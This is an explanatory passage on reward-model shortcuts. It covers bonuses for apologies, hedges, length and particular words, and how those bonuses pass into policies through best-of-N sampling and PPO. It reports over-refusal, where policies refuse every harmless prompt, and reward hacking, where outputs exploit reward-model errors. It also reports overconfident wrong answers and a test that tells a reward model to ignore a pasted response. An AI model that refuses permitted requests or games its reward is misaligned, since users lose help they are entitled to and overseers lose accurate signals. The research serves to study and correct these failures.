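Wu and colleagues used paraphrases in training as well, to make reward models depend less on exact wording. They started with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate individual responses instead of comparing pairs, and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each response. For a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

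The first term pulls the score towards the human rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Wu and colleagues mostly used 10. For comparison, they trained another model that treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating as the original.

Each cell below gives accuracy on the original pairs, followed by average accuracy after the changes in reWordBench:

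| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% → 78.3% | 70.6% → 54.1% | 84.6% → 75.3% | 86.6% → 65.9% |
| Paraphrases as extra data | 93.0% → 80.8% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 85.2% → 67.0% |
| Penalty on score differences | 90.5% → 82.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on the altered pairs by about 3 to 4 points in every category but safety. It also helped with changes that have little to do with paraphrasing. In one of these, Wu and colleagues pasted the chosen response in front of the prompt and told the model to ignore it. They report that this cut the standard model's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%. With the penalty at its usual strength, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and at twice that strength from 80.2% to 72.0%.

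On safety pairs, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 9.2 points to 5.8, but only because accuracy on the original pairs was lower. After the changes, the standard model was still 2.2 points more accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but it has no explicit maths or code either, and reasoning improved. The penalty did help on paraphrased safety pairs, where subtracting the drops Wu and colleagues report leaves accuracy at roughly 73% for the standard model and 75% with the penalty. Using the paraphrases as extra data gave about 77%.

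Wu and colleagues also tested whether the more robust reward model picks better responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. LLM judges preferred the robust model's choices overall, in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's choices. To check that length wasn't responsible, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison in three settings with responses of nearly equal length, including one where they had further trained the language model on the selected responses. With Llama 3 as the judge, the robust model won 58%, 57% and 52% of the comparisons in the three settings. With Qwen2.5, it won 50%, 54% and 47%. Each setting had only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 6 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the advantage remains, but Qwen2.5's verdicts are consistent with no advantage.

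A more basic problem is that the method may not remove shortcuts such as "sorry". Wu and colleagues told Llama 3 to keep the style when paraphrasing, so an apologetic refusal will usually remain apologetic. The penalty then trains the reward model to score "I'm sorry, but I can't help" and "I apologise, but I'm unable to assist" alike, but the model can do this and still give both a bonus for apologising. Removing the bonus would require pairing each apologetic refusal with a version that refuses just as clearly without apologising.

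## What reward models learn from these pairs

An edit test can show that an evaluator responds to a word, but not how it came to do so. We can calculate what very simple reward models should learn from their training pairs.

### The best weight for one word

Take the reward model that checks only for "sorry" and train it on the invented set of 1,000 safety pairs. If the word adds $w$ points to a response's score, the margin is $w$ in the 250 pairs where only the chosen response has it, $-w$ in the 50 where only the rejected response does, and 0 in the other 700. The total Bradley–Terry loss is

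$$L(w) = 250\ln(1+e^{-w}) + 50\ln(1+e^{w}) + 700\ln 2$$

Setting its slope to zero gives the bonus of about 1.6 points mentioned earlier:

$$-\frac{250}{1+e^{w}} + \frac{50\,e^{w}}{1+e^{w}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{w} = \frac{250}{50} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$$

With this bonus, the model gives the response containing "sorry" a 5/6 probability of being the better one, which is exactly how often it is better in the discordant pairs. Training therefore copies the link between the word and the label without exaggerating it.

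According to Wu and colleagues, the box always marks the correct solution in RewardBench's maths pairs. If someone trained a crude model on pairs like these, with a bonus for the box, raising the bonus would always lower the loss a little further, so the bonus would have no best value. It would keep growing until training stopped or a penalty on large weights outweighed the gain.

### When the word and the content disagree

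Real reward models also read content. Suppose the crude model gains a second signal, which looks at what each response does and favours the better one 80% of the time. Suppose also that once we know which response is better, the position of "sorry" tells us nothing about whether the content signal is right. The 1,000 pairs then divide as follows:

| | Content signal favours the better response | Content signal favours the worse response |
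|---|---|---|
| **"Sorry" only in the better response** | 200 | 50 |
| **"Sorry" only in the worse response** | 40 | 10 |
| **"Sorry" in both or neither** | 560 | 140 |

Under these assumptions, the odds from the two signals multiply, so their logarithms add. The loss is lowest with a weight of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ on the word and $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ on the content. The margin of one response over another is

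$$m = 1.61\,s + 1.39\,c$$

where $s$ is 1 if only the first response has "sorry", −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The value of $c$ is 1 if the content signal favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second.

A curt refusal can score lower than a harmful answer that begins "Sorry for the wait!" Even if the content signal correctly favours the refusal, the refusal's margin is $1.39 - 1.61 = -0.22$. The model therefore gives the refusal a 4/9 (0.44) probability of winning, and choosing the higher-scoring response selects the harmful answer.

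The word and the content point to different responses in 90 of the training pairs. The response with "sorry" is the better one in 50 of these, so following the word is right more often than following the content. Using the word as well as the content lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises accuracy from 80% to 81%. But if "sorry" is equally common in the better and worse responses of the discordant pairs in new data, the model's accuracy falls to 71%, while a model that used only the content would still get 80%.

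The result reverses if the model reads content more reliably. With a content signal that is right 90% of the time, the content's weight rises to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and the refusal scores 0.59 points higher, giving it a 0.64 probability of being preferred. The turning point is 5/6, or 83%, the precision of the word itself. Above that level, content outweighs "sorry" when the two conflict, so the word's position no longer affects which response scores higher, but the 1.61-point bonus still widens or narrows the margin.

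The best reward models rank responses correctly for most of RewardBench 2's safety prompts, so a word with this weight would decide few of those comparisons. It would matter more in pairs whose content is harder to judge, such as a refusal and a response that complies only in part.

The best weight for "sorry" depends heavily on the assumption that the word and the content signal are independent. Suppose the content signal is right 90% of the time, including when it disagrees with "sorry", and the two agree in 275 of the 300 discordant pairs because both mostly detect refusals. (If they were independent, they would agree in 230.) The word then adds no information to the content signal, so its best weight is 0, although it still splits the pairs 250 to 50. The count for "sorry" alone therefore doesn't determine what weight a model that also reads content should learn.

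The calculation also assumes that the score is a sum of two cues, that data is plentiful, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. A real model can learn that an apology counts for more in some contexts than in others. It may also learn to detect an easy word long before it learns to evaluate the content, and developers often stop training after one or a few passes through the data.

### Rules with memorised exceptions

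The crude model has only one number to adjust, so it misranks the 50 pairs that have "sorry" in the rejected response. A reward model with a billion parameters can memorise those pairs. It could then rank every training pair correctly and still favour "sorry" in pairs it hasn't seen.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found signs of this behaviour. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B 25 times on different parts of the same dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. A pair's memorisation score is

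$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{held out}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over runs. If the models give the chosen response an average probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.40 otherwise, the score is 0.55. If they give it 0.95 in both cases, the score is 0, because they can rank the pair without having seen it. To make memorisation visible, Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one.

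The reward models learned from two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 pairs. Its users began each conversation by rating up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models. The part of COMMUNITY used here has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs, and a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the responses. The reward models reached 63% accuracy on held-out pairs from PRISM and 69% on those from COMMUNITY. Neither dataset concentrates on safety or maths, so the results apply to wording in those areas only where the features are refusals, apologies or hedges.

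Verhoeven and colleagues used software and language models to label each response for 84 features, such as length, emotion and compliance, to find out which kinds of pairs the reward models memorised. They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance on a pair from these features and the datasets' own information about users and responses. They measured how much each feature mattered using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

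In PRISM, the most important feature was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models consistently favoured some of the 21 language models over others. When the usually weaker model had written the chosen response, the reward models often ranked the pair wrongly unless they had trained on it. The "step by step" opener in RewardBench 2's maths responses may likewise predict the label because it indicates which model wrote the response.

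But the result doesn't prove that the reward models recognise authors by their style. The reward models ranked the 21 models much as the users did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. A reward model that ignored style and judged quality well would also prefer the better models' responses and be wrong more often when a user preferred a weaker model's response. Rewriting each response in another model's style would separate the two explanations.

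In COMMUNITY, the reward models did worse on pairs from one group of users, those with no more than a secondary education, especially when these pairs were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues found that this group did not differ from other users in English proficiency or topics, but that nearly everyone in it had joined in a second wave of recruitment. They concluded that the models had memorised an artefact of the data collection.

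A reward model is never given a user's education or recruitment wave. If it guessed either from the prompt alone, the guess would shift both responses' scores equally and cancel in the margin between them. To use either, it would have to connect something in these users' prompts with the kinds of responses they chose. Education and wave overlap so heavily that their effects can barely be separated in this data. The pairs may also just have noisier labels, and a model can only get a random label right by memorising it.

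Surface features predicted the models' performance better on held-out pairs than on training pairs, which is the clearest sign of shortcuts. In PRISM, the average effect of length and complexity was 0.36 on held-out pairs and 0.15 on training pairs. The models generally scored longer responses higher. They learned individual exceptions in training but still favoured longer responses on unfamiliar pairs. A separate analysis, which used features discovered by an algorithm instead of a preset list, found that the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs often had very short chosen responses, some only one word long.

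Safety-related features show the same pattern. The table below gives the results for PRISM. A positive number means that the reward models did better on a pair when the chosen response had the feature and the rejected one didn't.

| Feature | Pairs in which the responses differ | Effect on training pairs | Effect on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 35.2% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Partial compliance | 23.2% | +0.14 | +0.39 |
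| Hedging | 28.8% | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Disclaimer | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Refusal | 1.7% | −0.07 | −0.12 |

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general preference for compliance and have to memorise the cases where a refusal was better. The evidence for the general preference is strong, but the evidence for memorisation comes more from disclaimers than from refusals. When the team directly estimated effects on the memorisation score, they found 0.11 for disclaimers and only 0.02 for refusals. COMMUNITY can't settle the question because only about one in 10,000 of its pairs has one response that refuses and one that doesn't.

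Apologies had a small effect in PRISM, opposite to their effect in the invented safety pairs. When the chosen response's opening sentence looked more like an apology, the reward models did slightly worse, by 0.07 on held-out pairs and 0.03 on training pairs. These figures are on a different scale from the table because a classifier scored how apologetic each response was. This suggests that the models give apologies lower scores. In ordinary chat, an apology often introduces a refusal the user didn't want, whereas in safety pairs the refusal is usually the chosen response. The same word can therefore raise or lower a response's score, depending on the mix of pairs.

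Hedging had almost no effect in PRISM, although the two responses differed in hedging in more than a quarter of the pairs. In COMMUNITY, more hedging in the chosen response was associated with slightly worse performance on held-out pairs.

As Verhoeven and colleagues say, all these figures are associations, not causal estimates. Individual scores are also noisy because there were only five held-out runs per pair. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results on PRISM, but much larger reward models may rely less on surface rules.

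### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary, rather than a chosen set of words, as the complete response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine were from the top 20 on RewardBench's leaderboard. Each model based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 responses, and each one based on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

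Models from the same developer could differ widely. One ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words about violence at the bottom. Another gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and most of its lowest-ranked entries were fragments of computer code, but it scored "homosexuals" below nearly all of the code.

Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups score badly because they appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data. That would be the same mechanism that produces the bonus for "sorry", but with the opposite sign. They didn't count the words in any training set, so this remains a conjecture.

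To study sentiment, they used two published lists that rate words as positive or negative. Positive words scored higher as answers to the "greatest" question, as they would with a good judge. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and half of the models were more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones.

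Changing the question in this way also tests for flat bonuses. A word that gets extra points whatever the prompt should score well as an answer to both "best" and "worst", and a few words did. They included "depends", which is close to a hedge, and "impossible", which Christian and colleagues classify as a refusal. But "depends" is a sensible answer to both questions, so its scores may not reflect a bonus for hedging.

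The models also tended to give common words higher scores than rare ones. For the "best" question, this link was statistically significant in all ten models. But positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and when Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the link was significant in only two models. With the same control, the number fell from eight to five for "greatest" but rose from seven to eight for "worst". Word frequency may therefore affect scores independently of sentiment, but any such effect depends on the question.

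Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect of frequency comes from the language model on which the reward model is built, which learned from ordinary text which words are common. They also found that reward models built on the same base model ranked words slightly more alike, even after accounting for their positions on the leaderboard. If the suggestion is right, a reward model may favour a word for reasons unrelated to the preference pairs. Researchers have to compare the model before and after training on the pairs to show that the pairs taught it the preference.

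These experiments say little about wording in safety and maths pairs. None of the main questions asked for anything dangerous or for a calculation, and "sorry" is simply a poor answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" The bonus that matters in a refusal is the difference

$$r(x, \text{"I'm sorry, but I can't help"}) - r(x, \text{"I can't help"})$$

and scoring "sorry" on its own doesn't measure it. A reward model normally computes its score after reading the whole response, so a word's effect can depend on everything around it. One-word responses are also very different from the paragraphs that most reward models train on. The low scores for "homosexuals" are worrying, but they don't show how the model would score a long response that used the word appropriately.

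Christian and colleagues also searched for longer responses with extreme scores on one small reward model, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to push the score up or down. Responses that called the question subjective scored highly for both "best" and "worst", even when the search began from a row of x's. But many of the highest-scoring responses were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write.

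A more relevant search would start from a full refusal and try every token in one fixed position, keeping the rest of the response the same. That would show whether the reward model scores the response higher with "sorry" in that position than with thousands of other words.

### Hedges in a politeness experiment

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, compared reward models before and after training on sets of 1,000 pairs, mainly to find out whether pairs that favoured harmful advice on one subject would make a model favour harmful advice on others. As a control, they also trained models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses gave sound advice and the politer one was chosen.

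The control is informative about hedges because the politer responses contained 37% more hedges, averaging 6.05 per response against 4.43. Puri and Prakash then tested the model on 799 new pairs, each with one harmful and one sound piece of advice on subjects from medicine to home repairs. The rank correlation between the reward margin and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 before the politeness training to 0.26 after it. With this many pairs, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

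The chosen and rejected responses differed in more than hedging. The chosen ones were 29% longer, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected ones did. Longer responses contain more hedges, but the rates are almost equal, at about 4.4 and 4.1 hedges per 100 tokens. In the one control pair that Puri and Prakash publish, the rejected response is the one full of phrases like "it might be useful" and "in many cases". The pairs therefore provided little training signal for preferring hedged wording over length or cheerfulness.

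Length could also explain part of the correlation in the test. Puri and Prakash point out that the original reward model already favoured longer responses, so the training didn't introduce that preference. But training may have strengthened it, and they don't report how closely the trained model's margins followed length.

The higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives more points for a hedge, either, because the politeness training shrank all the margins. In the Llama-based model, their standard deviation fell from 13.3 to 2.3 points. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, a response with one standard deviation more hedging than its rival gained about 0.9 points before training ($0.07 \times 13.3$) and 0.6 afterwards ($0.26 \times 2.3$). The points gained from hedging may even have fallen, while the differences due to the quality of the advice fell much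 further.

Which response scores higher depends on the relative size of these effects, so hedges could still matter more after training. The original model never preferred the harmful advice in the 799 pairs, but the model trained on politeness preferred it in 9.5% of them. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedges may be responsible, because the harmful responses in the test contained an average of 3.4 hedges, compared with 2.6 in the sound ones. But the sound advice still scored an average of 3 points higher, so a gain of 0.6 points could change the result only in pairs that were already close.

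They also suggest that the model may instead have learned to prefer reassurance. The politer responses in the training pairs were often more reassuring and less specific, and so was much of the harmful advice in the test. A model that preferred reassurance would therefore make the same mistakes even if it ignored hedges.

The experiment gives fairly direct evidence that a reward model's scores can become more closely tied to hedging after brief training. It gives only indirect evidence about safety pairs, because it didn't test refusals or apologies, and none about maths wording. Showing that the hedges themselves caused the change would require training pairs that differ only in hedging, as in experiments that plant a single cue in the data.

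## Effects on language models trained against these rewards

A small error in a reward model's scores can have a large effect on what a language model writes. With the two-cue weights from the previous section, an apologetic refusal of a harmless request scores 0.22 points higher than a good answer, which corresponds to the reward model assigning a 56% probability that the refusal is better. A system that always returns the higher-scoring of the two responses will return the refusal every time.

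In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy refuses a harmless request with an apology 5% of the time and otherwise gives a good answer. If the reward model scores the refusal above every good answer, the system returns a refusal whenever the sample contains one. The probability of this is $1 - 0.95^N$, or 19% for four responses, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. In practice, good answers vary in score, and the best would sometimes beat the refusal. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, warns that a larger $N$ can make it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

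A softer rule picks a response at random, giving higher-scoring responses a higher probability. If the probabilities are proportional to $e^r$, the rule picks a refusal over a single good answer 56% of the time, which matches the reward model's estimate. In a worked example with a known true reward, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such a rule reduced the "winner's curse", the tendency of the top-scoring response to be overrated by the reward model.

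Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the policy may often generate responses that it would almost never have generated at the start, and behaviour learned on one prompt can carry over to others.

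The penalty for drifting from the starting model, described earlier, limits this change. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training in the ideal case multiplies the odds of the refusal by $e^{0.22/\beta}$, or $(5/4)^{1/\beta}$. Starting from 5%, the refusal rate would rise to 6% with $\beta = 1$, 33% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 82% with $\beta = 0.05$. With no penalty, it would approach 100%. The penalty applies to errors and real improvements alike, so a penalty strong enough to suppress needless refusals also holds back better answers. It also doesn't remove refusals that the starting model already gives.

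### One word followed from pairs to policy

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a language model whose better responses tended to contain "AI", then had GPT-4.1 rank its responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The word appeared only in the chosen response in 41.2% of the resulting pairs, and only in the rejected response in 0.1%. In comparisons between otherwise similar responses, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the version with "AI" 77% of the time.

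Picking the best of 16 responses raised the share containing "AI" from 20% to 60%, and PPO raised it to 100%. The increase could also have had causes other than the reward model's preference for the word. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with four other reward models, all of which favoured the version without "AI" when the responses were otherwise similar. The word still became more common, because this policy's better responses contained it.

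To isolate the effect of the skewed pairs, PPO was run on two ordinary models, in which the word "AI" had no link with quality, using reward models that had learned from those pairs. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. Supervised fine-tuning can't explain these increases, since it came before the starting measurement. However, there was no matching PPO run with a reward model trained on balanced pairs, so PPO might have caused the smaller increase in some other way, for instance by making responses longer.

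### Over-refusal

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more extreme effect with refusals at OpenAI. After PPO training, one policy refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Its reward model was trained on human ratings, and safety examples made up only 1% of its training data.

They traced the problem to the preference pairs. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the worse responses, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. (The ratio in RewardBench's safety pairs is about two to one.) A model that checked only for refusals would learn from a three-to-one split to give them a bonus of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ points. OpenAI's reward model gave needless refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers, so the policy lost very little reward by refusing everything.

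To correct this, Mu and colleagues added a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50 to the worse responses for every harmless prompt. The next policy no longer refused everything. This is fairly direct evidence that the pairs caused the problem, although the paper doesn't rule out other changes between the two runs. We also can't tell from this result whether the reward model gave a bonus for apologising.

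Their main proposal was to score refusals by explicit rules. For requests such as those for criminal advice, the ideal response briefly apologises and says the model can't comply, without judgemental language or unnecessary length. A user who says they want to self-harm should get a gentler refusal, with an apology that acknowledges their emotional state. The policy should comply with harmless requests.

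A language model estimates the probability that each of several statements about a response is true, such as "contains a short apology". The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are features based on those probabilities, and the $w_i$ are weights fitted to synthetic comparisons. There are separate rules for each type of request, so an apology can earn points in a justified refusal without earning any in a needless one.

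Researchers on the team compared three large policies without seeing which one had written each response:

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human-feedback policy refused 15% of harmless prompts even though its reward model was trained on the corrected pairs. In a separate automated test, it refused only 4.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which make up most of the harmless prompts in the comparison above. Its other needless refusals therefore probably came mainly from real users' prompts that a moderation model had flagged but the researchers judged harmless.

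The human safety data went into supervised fine-tuning as well as the reward model, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The paper's appendix has more informative results for a smaller policy. (Two column headings there appear to be swapped, and the figures below follow the order that matches the main text.) The share of harmless prompts that the policy didn't refuse was 97% after fine-tuning on helpfulness data alone and 89% after fine-tuning on the human safety data. PPO against the human-feedback reward model then lowered it to 75%, so both stages seem to have contributed to over-refusal. When Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to the same reward model, the share was 92%, which also suggests that the reward was partly responsible.

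PPO changed the wording of refusals too. With the human-feedback reward model, the share of harmful prompts refused in the required style rose from 54% to 94%. That style includes a brief apology but also excludes judgemental language and other faults, so the figures don't measure how much more often the policy apologised.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning can cause over-refusal without any reward model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses models from 2023 that refused innocent requests because of words like "kill". It attributes these refusals to training methods and the developers' data curation guidelines, and reports that such refusals have since become less prominent.

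According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing remedies do little to explain why models trained with correct safety labels still refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's first run suggests one possible reason, which is that the data can contain too few examples of needless refusals even when every label is correct.

### Hedges and stated confidence

Preference data can also make a policy hedge less. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the datasets used to train a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, an unpaired odds ratio of about 0.89. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so annotators seem to have disliked hedging without particularly liking confidence.

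For questions about capital cities, the reward model gave plain replies an average of 4.03 points, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", −1.86. A model that detected only hedges would learn a penalty of about 0.12 points from the dataset counts, so those counts can't account for the gap of nearly 6 points between plain and hedged replies. The replies in this test apparently stopped before naming a city, which may have affected the scores. Confident replies also scored more than 3 points below plain ones, so the reward model may penalise introductory phrases in general.

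Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned one used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained with human feedback did the opposite. Supervised fine-tuning alone therefore probably doesn't explain the shift, unless OpenAI also changed the fine-tuning data between versions. For Llama 2, they could compare the base model only with one that had gone through both stages, so supervised fine-tuning could also explain the difference there. They also tested OpenAssistant's reward model, which wasn't used to train either the GPT-3 or the Llama 2 models.

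Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, provide a better test of the reward model's role, using numerical confidence instead of hedges. They added either a low confidence score (0 to 3) or a high one (7 to 10) to identical responses. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions, even when the response was originally the rejected one.

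They then trained policies from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. The table gives calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 9.3 | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| PPO without confidence prompts | 6.8 | 17.3 | 42.5 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 9.6 | 22.2 | 54.8 |
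| The same, with a recalibrated reward model | 2.7 | 12.1 | 39.9 |

The last two rows show the effect of the reward model alone, because both policies had the same starting point and prompts. Leng and colleagues had further trained one of the two reward models to favour high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The policy trained against that model had a calibration error 7 to 15 points lower on these three question sets.

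Their claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration has weaker support. With direct answers, this Llama model's calibration error fell on four of the six datasets, including the three above. Calibration error can fall just because accuracy improves. For example, a model that always claims 90% confidence has an error of 20 points at 70% accuracy but 10 points at 80%. So the reward model could encourage overconfidence even while PPO reduces calibration error by making more answers correct.

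Reward models in a more recent test also penalised hedges. *One Bias After Another* (2026) holds that a hedged correct answer should score higher than a wrong answer stated directly. Adding uncertainty to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All of them also preferred wrong answers stated directly to hedged ones. No policy was trained against these reward models.

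*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured the output of language models instead and found that 75.3% of their wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), so a hedge was still some indication that an answer was wrong. These results are consistent with training that discourages hedging, but they don't show whether the cause is the reward model, supervised fine-tuning or something else. The PRISM results from Verhoeven and colleagues also suggest that not all preference data discourage hedges.

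### Overused words

Human feedback may also explain why language models overuse words like "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The "Base" version had no preference training, while "Instruct" had supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times per million in Instruct's. The Base rate reflects only about one occurrence in the whole sample, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

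Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer the words that the Instruct model used more than the Base model did. They had Instruct write many versions of abstracts, then selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version scored much higher for these words. They recruited raters mostly from Africa, because technology companies often hire feedback workers in the Global South. After exclusions, 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of these words.

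A chi-square test suggests this result is unlikely to be chance ($p < 0.01$), but it treats ratings as independent even when they come from the same person or concern the same pair. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this. Its $z$ value of 33 comes from comparing the preference with 0%, but the relevant comparison is 50%. Against 50%, $z$ is only about 1.5, so the evidence for a general preference is weak. When the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", raters chose it 46.6% of the time, so a preference for that word is unlikely to explain its increase.

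If the preference is real, it could matter despite being small. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.10 points. With $\beta = 0.05$, training would multiply the odds of the preferred version by almost 7.

But Juzek and Ward didn't train a reward model or a policy on their ratings, and the Base and Instruct models differ in supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. They argue that fine-tuning isn't known to cause this kind of overuse, but that doesn't rule it out as a cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) also attributes overuse of the "not X but Y" construction mainly to human feedback. It compares human writing with text from instruction-tuned models, and acknowledges that this comparison can't identify the cause.

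None of these studies traces a maths phrase such as "step by step" from preference pairs through a reward model to a policy. A direct test would train two reward models, one on the original pairs and one on pairin which the phrase is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, then use each to train a copy of the same policy. The test should compare how often the two policies use the phrase in correct and incorrect solutions separately, because a policy could use it more often just by getting more answers right.

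## Training changes that reduce reliance on wording

Developers can try to remove a shortcut by changing the preference pairs, the training objective or the finished reward model. Changing the pairs could, for example, correct the imbalance in the invented set of 1,000 safety pairs, where "sorry" appears only in the chosen response in 250 pairs and only in the rejected response in 50.

### Adding pairs in which the apology is wrong

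The crude model's bonus of 1.6 points for "sorry" comes from the discordant ratio of 5. If a developer adds 200 pairs with "sorry" only in the rejected response, the split becomes 250 to 250, the ratio drops to 1, and the best bonus becomes $\ln 1 = 0$. Keeping the old bonus would raise the average loss on the discordant pairs from 0.69 to 0.99, so training pushes the bonus towards 0.

Some of the added pairs could have harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" as the rejected one. OpenAI added similar pairs to stop its policy from refusing everything. These pairs teach the reward model that a refusal can be wrong, but the rejected response contains both an apology and a refusal, so the model can't learn which one made the response worse.

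Other pairs could have harmful prompts, with "I can't help with that" as the chosen response and "Sorry for the wait! First, find a thin strip of metal" as the rejected one. In these pairs, the refusal is in the chosen response and the apology is in the rejected one. A developer who wants the model to judge apologies and refusals correctly needs both kinds of pair.

Deleting every "sorry" from the data would be worse. The training loss would then be the same whatever bonus the reward model gave the word, so training would not remove a bonus inherited from the base language model. That bonus would affect rewards again as soon as a policy wrote "sorry". Phrases like "I apologise" would still mark the refusals, and deletion would ruin responses that need the word, such as a letter of apology.

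Matching the counts can also overcorrect. In an earlier example, a content signal that was right 90% of the time fully explained the link between "sorry" and the label, so the word's best weight was already 0. If the content signal is also right in 90% of the 200 added pairs, the best weight becomes about −0.9, and the model penalises apologies. Developers should test how the reward model responds to the word before deciding how many pairs to add.

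*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related method on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The paper used 2,500 pairs from a Skywork training set. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A model that could detect only lists would learn to add 0.64 points for them, and a model that could detect only jargon would learn to add 0.18.

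In one study, researchers created new pairs by exaggerating a feature in a response and labelling the exaggerated version as worse. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of test comparisons, so most of it remained. Overall RewardBench accuracy was maintained. Labelling the exaggerated version as worse needs care, because the human raters, like the models, often favoured lists.

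*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to produce such pairs in bulk. Its method identifies a suspected bias in a reward model, then adds that bias to the rejected responses and leaves the chosen ones unchanged. The "Sorry for the wait!" pair has the same structure.

### Maths solutions in one writer's style

For maths, the equivalent is to have one writer produce both the correct and the wrong solution. In the earlier problem about the first 20 positive even numbers, the pair would be the two terse solutions, one ending in a boxed 420 and the other in a boxed 400. The reward model can't use style to tell which is correct, so it has to find the error.

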